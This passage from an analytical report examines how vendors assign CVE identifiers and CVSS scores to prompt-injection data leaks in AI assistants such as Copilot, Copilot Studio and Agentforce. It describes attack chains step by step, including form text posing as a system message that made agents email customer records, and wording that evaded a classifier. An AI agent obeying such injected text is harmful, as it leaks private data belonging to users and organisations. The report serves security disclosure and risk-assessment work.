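The current CVE Program rules, version 4.2.0, took effect on August 25, 2026. They define a vulnerability to include conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy." In a prompt-injection case, a CNA can therefore treat it as an implicit policy that a stranger's email must not control what an assistant does with private files, even if the vendor never wrote that down, because any user would expect it.

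Under narrower rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which supports Microsoft's refusal of Russell's Copilot reports. Insecure default settings should count, especially if they would surprise users or allow direct exploitation, but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not. Anthropic could rely on that last rule for Claude Desktop Extensions, since the user had switched off the approval prompts.

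The data leak PromptArmor demonstrated in Antigravity is a harder case. It worked with Google's recommended settings, so it looks like a vulnerability. But a CNA may exempt defaults that are "consistently well-documented and widely-known", and Google both listed the risk on its page for bug hunters and warned new users about data leaks. The exemption still seems a poor fit, because developers can't learn from a general warning that the default list of approved sites includes one where anyone can record incoming requests.

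Some defences are imperfect by nature, such as a classifier that looks for injected instructions. Under another rule, getting past one should not count as a vulnerability unless the defence is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Aim worded an email so that Microsoft's classifier missed it. That bypass alone would not have earned an identifier under this rule, though the leak that followed did. Reprompt is different because it exploited a flaw in the implementation. Microsoft's guardrails checked only the first of two identical requests.

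This rule causes trouble when the fix is itself a classifier. In an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Zenity says Microsoft rated an earlier Copilot Studio leak critical and fixed it within two months. Zenity's tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly trained a filter to block the malicious text. If someone later finds wording that gets through, Microsoft could call it a filter bypass, though it would be more accurate to say that the original leak is still open. The rules allow but don't require a CNA to assign a new identifier to whatever an incomplete fix leaves exposed.

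### One identifier for the model or one per product

Prompt injection affects every product built on a language model, so a CNA could in principle record it once, as a flaw in the model. Under the rules, products that inherit a weakness from a technology they use share a single identifier only if developers have no secure way to use that technology. Otherwise, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier.

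Thacker argues that developers can limit what a model's output can do, which implies that a model can be used securely. Microsoft's CVE identifiers fit this view because they name Copilot and Copilot Studio, not the models behind them. Someone who thinks no model can safely handle a stranger's text alongside private data would conclude the opposite and expect a single permanent CVE entry that no vendor could close.

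The rules also allow a design to become a vulnerability as expectations change. Their example is unencrypted network protocols, which engineers once accepted but now appear in CVE records. Under this rule, a CNA could, but doesn't have to, assign a CVE identifier to an agent that combines private data, outside text and a way to send messages, even before anyone demonstrates a leak.

### How much discretion a vendor has

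Most of these rules use "should", which the program defines as recommended, or "may", which it defines as discretionary. The vendor judges whether the evidence is sufficient, whether a default is insecure, whether a flaw violates an implicit policy and whether it could cause significant harm.

The rules lean towards assignment. When a supplier decides that a vulnerability exists in its product, other CNAs should agree, but no similar rule applies when a supplier denies one. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. This last rule helps only if the vendor admits to being unsure.

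Whether a leak gets an identifier depends as much on disclosure as on the definition of a vulnerability. A CNA should assign an identifier when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and the flaw is public or soon will be. It must not assign one to a flaw it doesn't intend to disclose, unless someone else has disclosed it or is expected to. A vendor can therefore fix a flaw on its own servers without creating a CVE record, as long as neither it nor the finder discloses the flaw. The rules recommend disclosure if a flaw could cause significant harm or if anyone outside the vendor needs to act or assess the risk, but the vendor decides whether either condition is met.

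A vendor's terms for accepting reports can therefore affect what reaches the catalogue. Since August 2026, every CNA has had to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that restrict assigning and publishing it. A CNA that offers no such way loses its right of first refusal. A vendor that took requests only through a bounty portal with a confidentiality clause could therefore lose the first say over assigning identifiers for its own products.

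### Hosted services

CVE identifiers are most obviously useful for software installed by customers, who can look up the affected version and replace it. A hosted assistant has no version for the customer to replace, and cloud companies often didn't issue identifiers for flaws in hosted services. In June 2024, Microsoft announced in the post *Toward greater transparency* that it would issue them for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to act. Google Cloud made a similar commitment that November.

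The CVE Program moved in the same direction that year. On its podcast, We Speak CVE, three board members discussed version 4.0 of the rules, under which assignment is "technology neutral". Under the current rules, a CNA must not base its decision solely on whether a product is a cloud service or uses AI. If every affected product exists only as a hosted service, the CNA must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" to the record. Security teams can use the tag to separate these records from those that require an update.

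Microsoft has followed its policy for several Copilot leaks. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows the tag on EchoLeak. SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in June 2026, received CVE-2026-42824. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link* (2026), the attack could expose emails, files and one-time login codes, but only if the victim clicked a link on a Microsoft domain. Microsoft normally rates a leak that needs a click as Important on its bug bar, one level below Critical, so the company seems to assign identifiers somewhat more widely than it promised.

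Google's practice with its assistants is harder to establish. Its commitment covered critical flaws in Google Cloud, but Gemini also works in Gmail, Calendar and a consumer app. Google would not consider an identifier for a leak it classes as social engineering, as it did with FireTail's hidden characters, because it would first have to accept the leak as a vulnerability.

In June 2025, Salesforce issued five CVE identifiers for flaws that the security company AppOmni had found in its Industry Cloud products. Its record on prompt injection is less clear. BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation* listed ForcedLeak, a 2025 leak with a score of 9.4, as "CVE-pending".

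### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

Capsule's two findings are closely comparable. ShareLeak affected Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and PipeLeak affected Salesforce's equivalent, Agentforce. In both, the attacker typed instructions into a form, and the agent emailed customer data to the attacker.

According to diyhaven858.wasmer.app's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), a copy of a VentureBeat article, ShareLeak worked as follows:

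1. The attacker filled in the comment field of a public SharePoint form. The text imitated a system message, the kind a developer uses to give a model its standing instructions.
2. Copilot Studio joined this text directly to the agent's real instructions without cleaning it first.
3. The agent followed the false instructions and looked up customer data in the SharePoint lists connected to it.
4. The agent sent the data to the attacker's address through Outlook.

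Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the email still went out. The customer's data loss prevention software, which looks for private data leaving the organisation, did not react because the agent used an authorised Outlook action.

PipeLeak began with text that an attacker entered in a company's online form for potential customers. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the attack took effect only when an employee asked the agent to review the new sales lead. The agent treated the attacker's text as part of the task, retrieved other leads with a built-in function and emailed them out. Capsule found no limit on how many records the agent would send, and the employee saw no sign that any data had left.

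| | ShareLeak | PipeLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft Copilot Studio | Salesforce Agentforce |
| Where the attacker writes | Comment field of a SharePoint form | Public form for sales leads |
| Data exposed | Customer records in SharePoint lists | Leads in the customer database |
| Way out | Email through Outlook | Email through the agent's own tool |
| Vendor's view | Vulnerability in the product | Route out depends on the customer's configuration |
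| CVE identifier | CVE-2026-21520 | None when Capsule published |

Capsule reported ShareLeak on November 24, 2025. Microsoft confirmed the flaw eleven days later and had patched it by mid-January. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official CVE record, shows that the company reserved the identifier on December 30 and published the record on January 22. The record has the tag for hosted services and a score of 7.5.

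Capsule called the decision to assign an identifier "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. EchoLeak was a precedent, but it affected an assistant that Microsoft had designed and connected itself. In Copilot Studio, the customer decides what the agent reads and what it can do. Microsoft treated the way its platform handled the form as its own flaw, though it could have blamed the customer for building a dangerous agent.

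The VentureBeat article describes data getting out after the safety mechanisms had flagged the request, but doesn't say that this happened after Microsoft's January patch. Claw Times later reported that the patch had not fully stopped the leak, which the evidence doesn't support.

### Was PipeLeak a configuration problem?

Salesforce accepted that the injection worked. According to CSO Online, the company described the data's exit route as "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional control that makes the agent ask a person before acting. There is a reasonable case for this position, since the customer chooses whether an agent may read public forms, query the sales database and send email, and Salesforce can't easily tell which emails the customer wants sent.

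The same could be said of ShareLeak, though, and Microsoft assigned it an identifier. Salesforce's best technical argument for treating PipeLeak differently would be that ShareLeak used a false system message. Copilot Studio failed to separate a form entry from the agent's standing instructions, and only Microsoft could fix that. In PipeLeak, as Capsule describes it, ordinary form text went straight into the agent's context. But this also happened inside Salesforce's platform, and a customer who wants an agent to review leads has to let it read them.

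Salesforce's position is weaker because the approval control is optional. If customers had to switch it on, the leak worked under the default settings, and the CVE rules are much stricter about insecure defaults than about changes a customer makes. Capsule made a similar argument, and its chief executive, Naor Paz, added that an agent whose every action needs approval is "not really an agent". Capsule has a commercial interest, since it announced $7 million in funding on the day it disclosed the leaks, but the point about defaults doesn't depend on its motives.

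If the problem was configuration-specific, that was also a reason to publish a CVE record, because customers needed to know that their settings determined whether data could leak. The rules recommend disclosure and an identifier when people outside the vendor have to act or assess the risk.

Salesforce later changed the default. Claw Times reports that Salesforce told VentureBeat it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation for email actions unless the customer turned that requirement off. This repair is substantial because it protects even customers who never heard of PipeLeak. Under the current rules, when a supplier changes a default to address a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree that the vulnerability existed. Salesforce could reply that the change was a precaution.

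Version 4.1.0 of the CVE Program rules was still in force at the time, and the program added much of its guidance on defaults only in August, so Salesforce's refusal may have been easier to defend in April. New rules do not change existing identifiers or published records, but PipeLeak had neither, so a request made now would presumably fall under version 4.2.0. Under those rules, PipeLeak should get an identifier because outsiders could reach private data through a feature working as supplied, and the vendor's own remedy was a safer default.

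### What a finder can do after a refusal

A finder who disagrees with a vendor can go to a higher level of the CVE Program. According to Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules*, a Root supervises a group of CNAs, and above the Roots are two Top-Level Roots, MITRE and the US agency CISA. A CNA of Last Resort handles vulnerabilities that no other CNA covers.

The procedure depends on whether the leak is public and on the vendor's reason for refusing:

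- If the leak is public, a Root decides after the vendor refuses or misses the 72-hour deadline. If it finds a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning about the refusal.
- If the leak is still private and the vendor says no vulnerability exists, the finder has to use the formal dispute process. The program recommends trying to settle the matter with the vendor first.
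- If the leak is private and the vendor accepts the vulnerability but won't assign an identifier, the finder can ask a CNA of Last Resort. A finder that is itself a CNA with suitable scope can assign one directly. Since August 2026, neither route has required a dispute.

Publishing therefore strengthens the finder's position by starting a deadline, but the finder can lose a bounty or the vendor's goodwill if the flaw is still open. Finders also can't bypass the vendor by going to a different CNA. According to VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority*, VulDB, a vulnerability database that accepts requests from the public, contacts the responsible CNA first and asks finders for a copy of any reply they have already received.

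The level above the vendor may not be fully independent of it. Google is the Root for organisations within its parent company, Alphabet, so a finder contesting a refusal by one part of Google may first have to persuade another part.

PipeLeak qualified for the 72-hour procedure once Capsule had published it. The list of changes in version 4.2.0 doesn't include this procedure, so it was already available in April. Neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online reports that anyone asked a Root to decide. Even if Salesforce had objected, a record could have gone ahead with the tag "disputed" and an explanation, and customers could have looked it up while the argument continued.

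### Command injection or prompt injection?

A CVE record also lists the type of weakness behind the flaw. Microsoft labelled ShareLeak CWE-77, command injection. Stack.watch's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes this weakness as software building a command from outside input without neutralising "special elements" that could change what the command does.

In a typical case, a program inserts a file name supplied by a user into an operating-system command. If the name contains a semicolon, the system may read the rest of the name as a second command. The programmer can prevent this by marking the semicolon as ordinary text, or by passing the name separately so that the system never treats it as a command.

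Language models have no fixed list of special elements. Aim's email to Copilot looked like office correspondence, and no character in it needed neutralising. CWE-1427, added to the CWE list in late 2024, describes the problem more closely. It covers products that put outside data into a model's prompt such that the model fails to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions.

CWE-1427 is a subtype of CWE-77, which is a subtype of CWE-74, the general category for injection. Microsoft's label for ShareLeak is therefore correct but less specific than it could be. For EchoLeak, Microsoft replaced CWE-77 with the more general CWE-74, which is the label in Intruder's copy of the record.

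The labels suggest different repairs. A developer who reads "command injection" will look for dangerous characters to remove. Removing them could have stopped the false system message in ShareLeak if the message relied on recognisable formatting, but the attacker could have tried again with a plain sentence. CWE-1427 points the developer to the way the product assembles the prompt and separates outside text from instructions.

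The full name of CWE-1427 begins "Improper Neutralization", which implies that a proper way to neutralise the text exists. Microsoft says its own method, Spotlighting, only lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Limiting what an agent can access or send while it handles untrusted text is a more dependable fix, but neither name refers to it.

The description of ShareLeak opens with the title of another type, CWE-200 ("Exposure of Sensitive Information to an Unauthorized Actor"), which names the result of the attack instead of its cause. The rules allow a record to list several types. For a chain such as EchoLeak, a CNA could list CWE-1427 together with the web flaws that let the data out. Readers would then know that correcting the link filter had fixed only part of the problem.

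### Counting prompt-injection CVEs

These labels make it hard to tell how many prompt-injection leaks have identifiers. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, wrote that similar leaks had already appeared in "a dozen different products". This was one experienced observer's informal count, and it doesn't show how many had CVE records.

Different ways of searching the catalogue would produce different totals. A search for "prompt injection" in the official descriptions would miss EchoLeak, which Microsoft described as "AI command injection", and ShareLeak, whose description doesn't mention AI. A search for CWE-1427 would also miss both. A search for CWE-77 would miss EchoLeak but find ShareLeak, along with many command injections that have nothing to do with language models. To get a useful count, someone would have to read the finders' reports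 and match them to the records by hand.

Even then, the number of identifiers would not equal the number of attacks, because one identifier can cover several. On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new zero-click attack chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They could get one identifier or three, depending on whether Microsoft can fix them independently. When a CNA is unsure, the rules recommend assigning only one.

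Counting CVE identifiers by vendor would be even more misleading. Microsoft would appear to have a worse record than Salesforce partly because it assigned an identifier to ShareLeak, while Salesforce assigned none to PipeLeak. A buyer who compared products this way would penalise the vendor that disclosed more.

### What is lost without a record

Customers can't patch a hosted service, so a CVE record is mainly useful to them for investigating past attacks. The VentureBeat article advises companies whose Copilot Studio agents respond to SharePoint forms to check their logs from November 24 to January 15 for signs of an attack. The flaw may be older than November 24, when Capsule found it, but the date gives investigators somewhere to start. Salesforce had published no advisory when Capsule disclosed PipeLeak, so customers had no official dates to work from and no official notice to turn on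 human approval before Salesforce made it the default.

A CVE record can be too vague to help customers. Microsoft published the ShareLeak record in January, and for nearly twelve weeks, until Capsule's account in April, it described an exposure of sensitive information in Copilot Studio without mentioning forms, email or injected instructions. The CVE rules recommend enough detail to distinguish a vulnerability from similar ones. This description would fit almost any data leak in the product, so customers could not have told from it which agents to examine.

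Researchers need identifiers to be sure they are discussing the same flaw. In September, Poireault (2026) reported another set of Agentforce leaks, called SalesBleed, in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*. To find out whether a new leak repeats PipeLeak, researchers have to compare the finders' articles, which use invented names and may omit details of the repair.

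Other catalogues can fill part of the gap, but less carefully. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, covers both of Capsule's findings. Its AI-generated explanation describes the flaws as having been "exploited in practice", apparently a misreading of Capsule's tests as real attacks. In ShareLeak's CVE record, CISA listed no known exploitation two days after the record was published. PipeLeak has no CVE record, so the claim can't be checked against one.

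## Why do similar leaks receive CVSS scores from 5.3 to 9.3?

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10. In March 2026 it gave 5.3 to CVE-2026-24299, another flaw that could let an outsider obtain private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. On the CVSS scale, the first is Critical and the second is Medium, a difference that can determine which flaw a security team deals with first. The gap comes from differences in four ratings, all of which are debatable when the vulnerable product is built on a language model.

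### The eight ratings and the formula

FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, describes the base score as a measure of severity that stays the same over time and across customers. The organisation that maintains the product usually calculates the score by choosing a value for each of eight metrics. In CVSS 3.1, the version used for these leaks, most of these values correspond to a fixed number.

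| Metric | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (0.68 and 0.5 if scope changes) |
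| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker must act | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage spreads to something under separate access control | Unchanged or Changed (selects the formula) |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | How much secrecy, accuracy or service the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

Scorers write their choices as a vector string. EchoLeak's starts with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, which means the attack comes over the network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges or user interaction. The rest is S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N, which means the scope changes, the loss of confidentiality is high, the loss of integrity is low, and availability is not affected.

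The formula has four steps:

1. Combine the losses: ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A).
2. Work out the impact. If the scope is unchanged, it is 6.42 × ISS. If the scope changes, it is 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15.
3. Work out the exploitability: 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.
4. Add impact and exploitability, multiply by 1.08 if the scope changes, cap the result at 10 and round up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0.

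The constants in the CVSS formula come from experts' judgments of severity, not measurements of harm. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, and the consultancy Deloitte & Touche then helped adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched those levels. The group accepted errors of half a point, so a combination of metric values that its members considered High can score as much as 9.3, which is EchoLeak's score. NIST (2022) notes that there has been no ground truth to check CVSS against, and that the equations rest on the expert opinion of their maintainers.

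### EchoLeak from 9.3 down to 5.3

With Microsoft's ratings, the arithmetic for EchoLeak is:

- ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568
- Impact = 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368^15 = 4.721 − 0.004 = 4.717
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3

In the next table, each row changes one more rating and keeps the changes above it.

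| Rating changed | Impact | Exploitability | Before rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Microsoft's vector) | 4.717 | 3.887 | 9.293 | 9.3 |
| Scope unchanged | 4.217 | 3.887 | 8.104 | 8.2 |
| No loss of integrity | 3.595 | 3.887 | 7.482 | 7.5 |
| User interaction required | 3.595 | 2.835 | 6.430 | 6.5 |
| High attack complexity | 3.595 | 1.620 | 5.215 | 5.3 |

The loss of confidentiality is High in every row, so a Copilot leak scored 5.3 can expose the same emails and files as one scored 9.3.

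### Scores of real leaks

Every score in the table belongs to at least one real Copilot flaw. GCVE reproduces the EchoLeak vectors from Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Microsoft's advisories contain its vectors for SearchLeak and CoSnitch, and the CVE record contains the one for CVE-2026-24299. *CVE-2026-26133*, a page by the patching-software company Action1, lists that leak at 7.1. The table omits the attack vector and privileges required metrics, which are Network and None in every vector listed.

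| Leak | Scorer | Score | Complexity | User interaction | Scope | C | I | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Announced at disclosure | 9.4 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Microsoft | 9.3 | Low | None | Changed | High | Low | None |
| EchoLeak | NVD | 7.5 | Low | None | Unchanged | High | None | None |
| CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) | Microsoft | 8.8 | Low | Required | Unchanged | High | High | High |
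| ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520) | Microsoft | 7.5 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | NVD | 7.5 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft | 6.5 | Low | Required | Unchanged | High | None | None |
| CVE-2026-26133 | Listed by Action1 | 7.1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Microsoft | 5.3 | High | Required | Unchanged | High | None | None |

A score is hard to interpret without its vector, and FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too. ForcedLeak, the Salesforce leak, was initially scored 9.1 but announced as 9.4. Under CVSS 3.1, a network attack that needs no privileges or user interaction scores 9.1 if it causes high losses of confidentiality and integrity, and 9.4 if it also causes a low loss of availability. These ratings are only one possible explanation for the two scores. ShareLeak's 7.5 fits the ratings that NVD gave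 EchoLeak. The 7.1 for CVE-2026-26133 would result from SearchLeak's ratings plus a low loss of integrity, but it would also result if the attacker needed a basic account and no user had to act.

Attacks with the same score can also differ. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) shows a Copilot flaw that scores 9.3 even though it requires user interaction. That requirement lowers the score, but a high loss of integrity offsets the reduction. The flaw's description, like those of several other Copilot flaws, is too short to establish whether prompt injection caused it.

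A copy of a vulnerability record can mix scores from different assessments. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists another Copilot leak at 8.2. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-53787* (2025), a security company's page on the same leak, shows 7.5 and a vector with no loss of integrity. But further down, the page lists integrity as Low and gives a time-adjusted score of 7.1, which fits 8.2 but not 7.5.

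That time-adjusted score, which FIRST calls the temporal score, multiplies the base score by three numbers that depend on whether exploit code exists, whether there is a fix and how certain the report is. Microsoft rates EchoLeak "Unproven", "Official Fix" and "Confirmed", which gives 9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.04, or 8.1 after rounding up. "Unproven" is a surprising choice for an attack that Aim had demonstrated, though Microsoft may have meant that nobody had published working code. A rating of "Proof-of-Concept" would have raised the temporal score to 8.4.

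The rating for the fix has more bearing on whether vendors remove the cause of a leak. FIRST defines an official fix as a complete solution from the vendor. The other options are a temporary fix, an unofficial workaround or no fix. None of these covers a permanent fix that closes one exfiltration channel but leaves the model following injected instructions. Microsoft therefore gets the same score reduction for closing a channel as for fixing the root cause.

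### Is asking a question user interaction?

EchoLeak did nothing until an employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the attacker's email. FIRST defines user interaction as Required if a user must take some action before an attacker can exploit the flaw. Its example is an attack that works only while an administrator is installing an application. The administrator is doing ordinary work and need not have touched anything the attacker sent, much like an employee who asks Copilot about annual leave.

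Microsoft and NVD nevertheless both rated EchoLeak's user interaction as None. If they had chosen Required, Microsoft's score would have been 8.2 and NVD's 6.5. None can be defended because people who have Copilot will ask it questions anyway, so the attacker only has to wait, and warning employees wouldn't help. None describes the danger better, but the wording of CVSS 3.1 favours Required, because the attacker can't make anyone ask the question. "Zero-click" is a looser term, since a zero-click attack can still depend on ordinary use of the product.

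Microsoft and NVD scored SearchLeak differently, although it should have been easier to score because the victim had to click a link. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated user interaction as Required and scored the leak at 6.5, while NVD gave it 7.5. NVD probably rated the leak as needing no user interaction, since that rating accounts for the same one-point gap in a similar flaw, CVE-2026-42827. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) shows Microsoft's score of 6.5 with user interaction required. SecuAlive's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026), a Japanese database's copy, shows 7.5 with no user interaction and every other rating the same.

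Microsoft's one-sentence descriptions of these flaws don't mention a click, and NVD's analysts seem to assume that no click is needed if none is mentioned. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025) compares the two organisations' ratings for 40 Microsoft vulnerabilities. The analysts changed the user-interaction rating from Required to None six times, each time noting that they had identified no user interaction. They made the opposite change once, where they had identified something like browsing or clicking a link. A vaguer description can therefore lead to a higher score from NVD, even if the vendor knows that a victim must click.

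### Does reaching private files change the scope?

A scope change alone raised EchoLeak's score from 8.2 to 9.3. FIRST defines scope by security authority, a mechanism such as an application or operating system that controls who can access what. The scope changes if a flaw in a component under one authority harms a component under another. A database that serves only one application counts as part of that application, even if it has its own access controls.

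The user's mailbox, SharePoint sites and Teams chats are arguably under a separate authority from Copilot. They existed before Copilot, people use them without it, and they have their own permissions, so the database exception does not cover them. But Copilot read only what the employee was already entitled to read. If the authority is the Microsoft 365 account system that grants those permissions, the attacker's email and the stolen files were both under it.

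An attack can be an "LLM scope violation" in Aim's sense and leave the CVSS scope unchanged. Aim used the term for untrusted text directing a model's use of trusted data. CVSS scope depends on which mechanism controls access, and the hostile email and a confidential email can sit in the same mailbox under the same controls.

NVD's analysts objected to Microsoft's rating of EchoLeak because they found it unclear whether the scope had changed. They wrote that they had found "No identification of security boundaries being crossed," and used the same wording for most of Microsoft's scope changes. Microsoft rated the scope as changed in 13 of the 40 vulnerabilities in the July 2025 comparison, and NVD agreed in only one. The analysts may have had too little information, so their objection is weak evidence that EchoLeak stayed within one authority.

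Microsoft has also been inconsistent. It rated the scope as changed for EchoLeak in June 2025 and, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), gave another Copilot leak an identical vector that October. It did so again for CVE-2026-24307 in January 2026. SearchLeak exposed emails and files much as EchoLeak did, but Microsoft rated its scope as unchanged. It did the same for CVE-2026-24299, CVE-2026-42827, CoSnitch and a leak in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026), whose ratings exactly match NVD's for EchoLeak. All five records date from March 2026 or later. Microsoft may have adopted NVD's stricter reading around then, but there are too few records to establish that, and CVE-2025-53787 appears with an unchanged scope as early as August 2025.

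### Is an attack that works only sometimes complex?

Prompt injection can be less reliable than many conventional exploits because a language model may follow an injected instruction once and ignore it the next time. Tenable found this when it attacked GitHub Copilot Chat through file names. In EchoLeak, the email also had to match whatever the employee asked.

FIRST rates attack complexity as Low if an attacker can expect repeatable success, and as High if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control and takes measurable effort to prepare or carry out. Low is the better rating when attempts are easy to repeat, even though an unreliable model seems to fit the definition of High. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand employees with almost no effort, and an attack that works on one in ten of them would still succeed about a hundred times. High makes more sense if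 a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker, such as alerting the victim.

Getting past a filter doesn't by itself make an attack complex under CVSS 3.1. FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker knows the product's default defences, so Aim's work on the wording that evaded Microsoft's classifier did not count towards complexity. Scorers must also assume that the product is configured in whatever way the attack needs, so Salesforce's argument that PipeLeak depended on the customer's settings would not have lowered a base score, though it might be a reason to withhold a CVE identifier.

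NVD's analysts look for more conventional obstacles when they rate attack complexity. In the July 2025 comparison, they lowered Microsoft's rating from High to Low five times, noting that they had found no race condition, no secret specific to the installation and no need to intercept traffic. None of these obstacles covers a model that follows injected instructions only some of the time. Microsoft rated the complexity of CVE-2026-24299 as High but gave no reason in its public description. With a Low rating, the leak would have scored 6.5, the same as SearchLeak.

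### What the attacker damages

FIRST rates confidentiality impact High if the attacker gets everything in the affected component, or if the attacker gets only part of it but that part causes direct, serious harm. EchoLeak fits the second condition because the email contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive item. A scorer could argue for Low because the model, not the attacker, chose the item, and that would lower NVD's score from 7.5 to 5.3. Both organisations chose High, which seems right for an attack that could expose passwords or contracts.

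Integrity is less clear. EchoLeak was presented as a way to steal data, but it also changed what Copilot wrote. Microsoft scored the loss of integrity as low, and NVD scored it as none. If an altered answer counts as a loss of integrity, nearly every successful prompt injection causes one, and SearchLeak would score 7.1 instead of 6.5. Microsoft did not apply that standard to SearchLeak.

CoSnitch was rated High for integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. The integrity rating is plausible because the attacker could plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory. The availability rating is harder to explain, because availability measures whether people can still use the service, and Microsoft's advisory lists only "Information Disclosure" as the impact. Without the integrity and availability impacts, CoSnitch would have scored 6.5, the same as SearchLeak.

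### Microsoft's word and Microsoft's number

Microsoft gives each flaw a CVSS score and a severity rating from its own system, in which Critical is the highest level and Important the next. On FIRST's separate scale, CVSS scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 9.0 or higher are Critical.

| Leak | CVSS score | FIRST's word | Microsoft's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59252 | 9.3 | Critical | Critical |
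| CoSnitch | 8.8 | High | Critical |
| CVE-2026-26133 | 7.1 | High | Important |
| SearchLeak | 6.5 | Medium | Critical |
| CVE-2026-24299 | 5.3 | Medium | Critical |

The severity labels and CVSS scores even rank the leaks in different orders. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) shows that Microsoft rated a leak with a score of 5.3 Critical, while Action1 lists the leak with a score of 7.1 as Important. A customer who first fixes everything scored above 7.0 would postpone two flaws that Microsoft rates Critical. This mismatch does little practical harm for hosted services, because Microsoft has already fixed the flaws, but it could mislead anyone who uses the scores to compare products.

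CVSS and Microsoft's severity ratings can reasonably differ somewhat because they measure different things. CVSS takes a point off if the theft needs a click, even though a stolen inbox is just as serious for its owner either way. But Microsoft's bug bar also accounts for clicks, and by its criteria SearchLeak should have been rated Important, not Critical. The Critical rating brings the leak within Microsoft's promise to issue CVE identifiers for critical cloud flaws.

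CISA rated the technical impact of both EchoLeak and CVE-2026-24299 as "total", although their CVSS scores differ by four points. It found that an attacker could automate EchoLeak but not CVE-2026-24299, which fits Microsoft's view that the second attack needed a user's help and was harder to carry out.

### How far scorers agree

NVD's comparisons are the best available evidence of how often NVD and Microsoft agree when rating Microsoft's vulnerabilities. In July 2025, they gave the same value in 263 of 320 individual ratings, or 82.2%. Two NVD reports show agreement of 79.1% on June 18, 2026 and 78.1% on June 23, and *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/07/2026* (2026) reports 246 of 320, or 76.9%. The vulnerabilities compared change between reports, so the decline doesn't prove that the scorers are disagreeing more often.

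The scores are less consistent than agreement on individual metrics suggests. In the July 2025 set, Microsoft and NVD gave the same value for all eight metrics in only 8 of the 40 vulnerabilities. They always agreed about the attack vector, which is usually obvious. Of their 57 disagreements, 13 were about scope, more than any other metric, and a change in scope can move a score by more than a point.

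These figures cover all kinds of Microsoft software, so we can't tell from them whether people disagree more about language models than about older products. The scorers also have different information, since Microsoft knows how its products work and the analysts seem to rely on public descriptions. A better test would give several scorers the same full account of a leak and compare their vectors. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 1.8 points higher than NVD did and SearchLeak one point lower, so these two cases don't suggest that it routinely plays down its own flaws.

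### What CVSS 4.0 changes

FIRST (2023) has since published CVSS 4.0, which changes each of the metrics that caused these scoring problems. Adoption has been slow. Microsoft still used version 3.1 to score CoSnitch in August 2026, and INCIBE's page on CVE-2025-53787 lists the 4.0 score as "Pending analysis".

- **User interaction** now has three values. None means that no user has to act, Passive covers limited, involuntary interaction in the course of normal use, and Active covers specific, deliberate steps. Asking Copilot an ordinary question fits Passive well. Clicking a crafted link, as in SearchLeak, is closer to Active.
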